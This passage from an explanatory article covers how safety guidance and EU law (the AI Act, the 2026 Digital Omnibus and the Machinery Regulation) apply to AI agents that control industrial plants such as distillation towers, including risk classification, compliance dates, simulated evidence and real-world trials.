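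The agencies also want plants to set thresholds at which control returns to a non-AI system, and to update their existing safety procedures to cover the new ways AI can fail. They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. Under this guidance, a language-model agent could still suggest a purity target but should not decide whether to override an interlock.

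All of this advice is voluntary and gives no figure for how accurate a simulator must be or how many runs are enough. The agencies note that current international AI standards mostly suit ordinary IT systems, and that AI may not meet the safety certification plants require.

### European law

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. An industrial control agent is most likely to fall into this category as a safety component. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, redefined that term.

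Under the new definition, a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, automation or similar purposes doesn't qualify unless a malfunction would endanger health and safety.

An agent that saves steam is close to this line. Its developer can say its purpose is optimisation, yet a bad move could start an overflow. Whether its failure "would endanger" anyone may depend on whether the interlock is taken into account. With the independent layers in the original example, the developer can argue that a failure would normally lead to an alarm or a shutdown, but that argument fails if everything shares one gauge. The amended definition doesn't settle the point, so the agent's legal category may well depend on the same analysis of layers as its safety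 case.

The date on which the rules apply depends on the equipment:

| Where the AI is a safety component | Which rules apply | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Supply of water, gas, heating or electricity | The AI Act's high-risk rules | From 2 December 2027 |
| Pressure equipment that needs an outside assessment, which may include the tower | The AI Act's high-risk rules, checked as part of the equipment's own assessment | From 2 August 2028 |
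| Machinery, such as a compressor | The Machinery Regulation, with new AI requirements | By 2 August 2028 |

The last row reflects a late change. The Omnibus took machinery out of most of the AI Act, and *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the European Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, expects that manufacturers will in principle avoid two separate assessments. The Machinery Regulation also covers software that acts as a safety component, as the IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes* points out, so a supplier can't avoid the regulation just by selling the agent without a machine.

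Neither the AI Act nor EU machinery law is clear about simulated evidence. The AI Act requires developers to test a high-risk system before it goes into service, against metrics and probability thresholds set in advance. Simulated tests can contribute to this, but the Act doesn't specify how closely a simulator must match the plant. Technical standards are supposed to supply such details, and their late arrival is one reason the European Union gave for changing the law. For machinery, the European Commission still has to write the requirements themselves.

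The Omnibus makes it easier to collect real evidence, because member states may now allow trials of high-risk AI in machinery under real conditions, following a plan that the developer agrees with the authorities. The AI Act normally limits such trials to six months, extendable once by another six. Six months without a failure would still be consistent with about six failures a year, so even after a successful trial, most of the safety case would depend on the other layers.

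Agents already in service when the high-risk rules start to apply will be exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Developers retrain control agents as the plant changes, and if retraining in an updated digital twin counts as a significant change, an agent installed in July 2028 could lose its exemption after the plant's first major overhaul. Otherwise, it could run for years under a control policy that nobody has assessed under the new rules.
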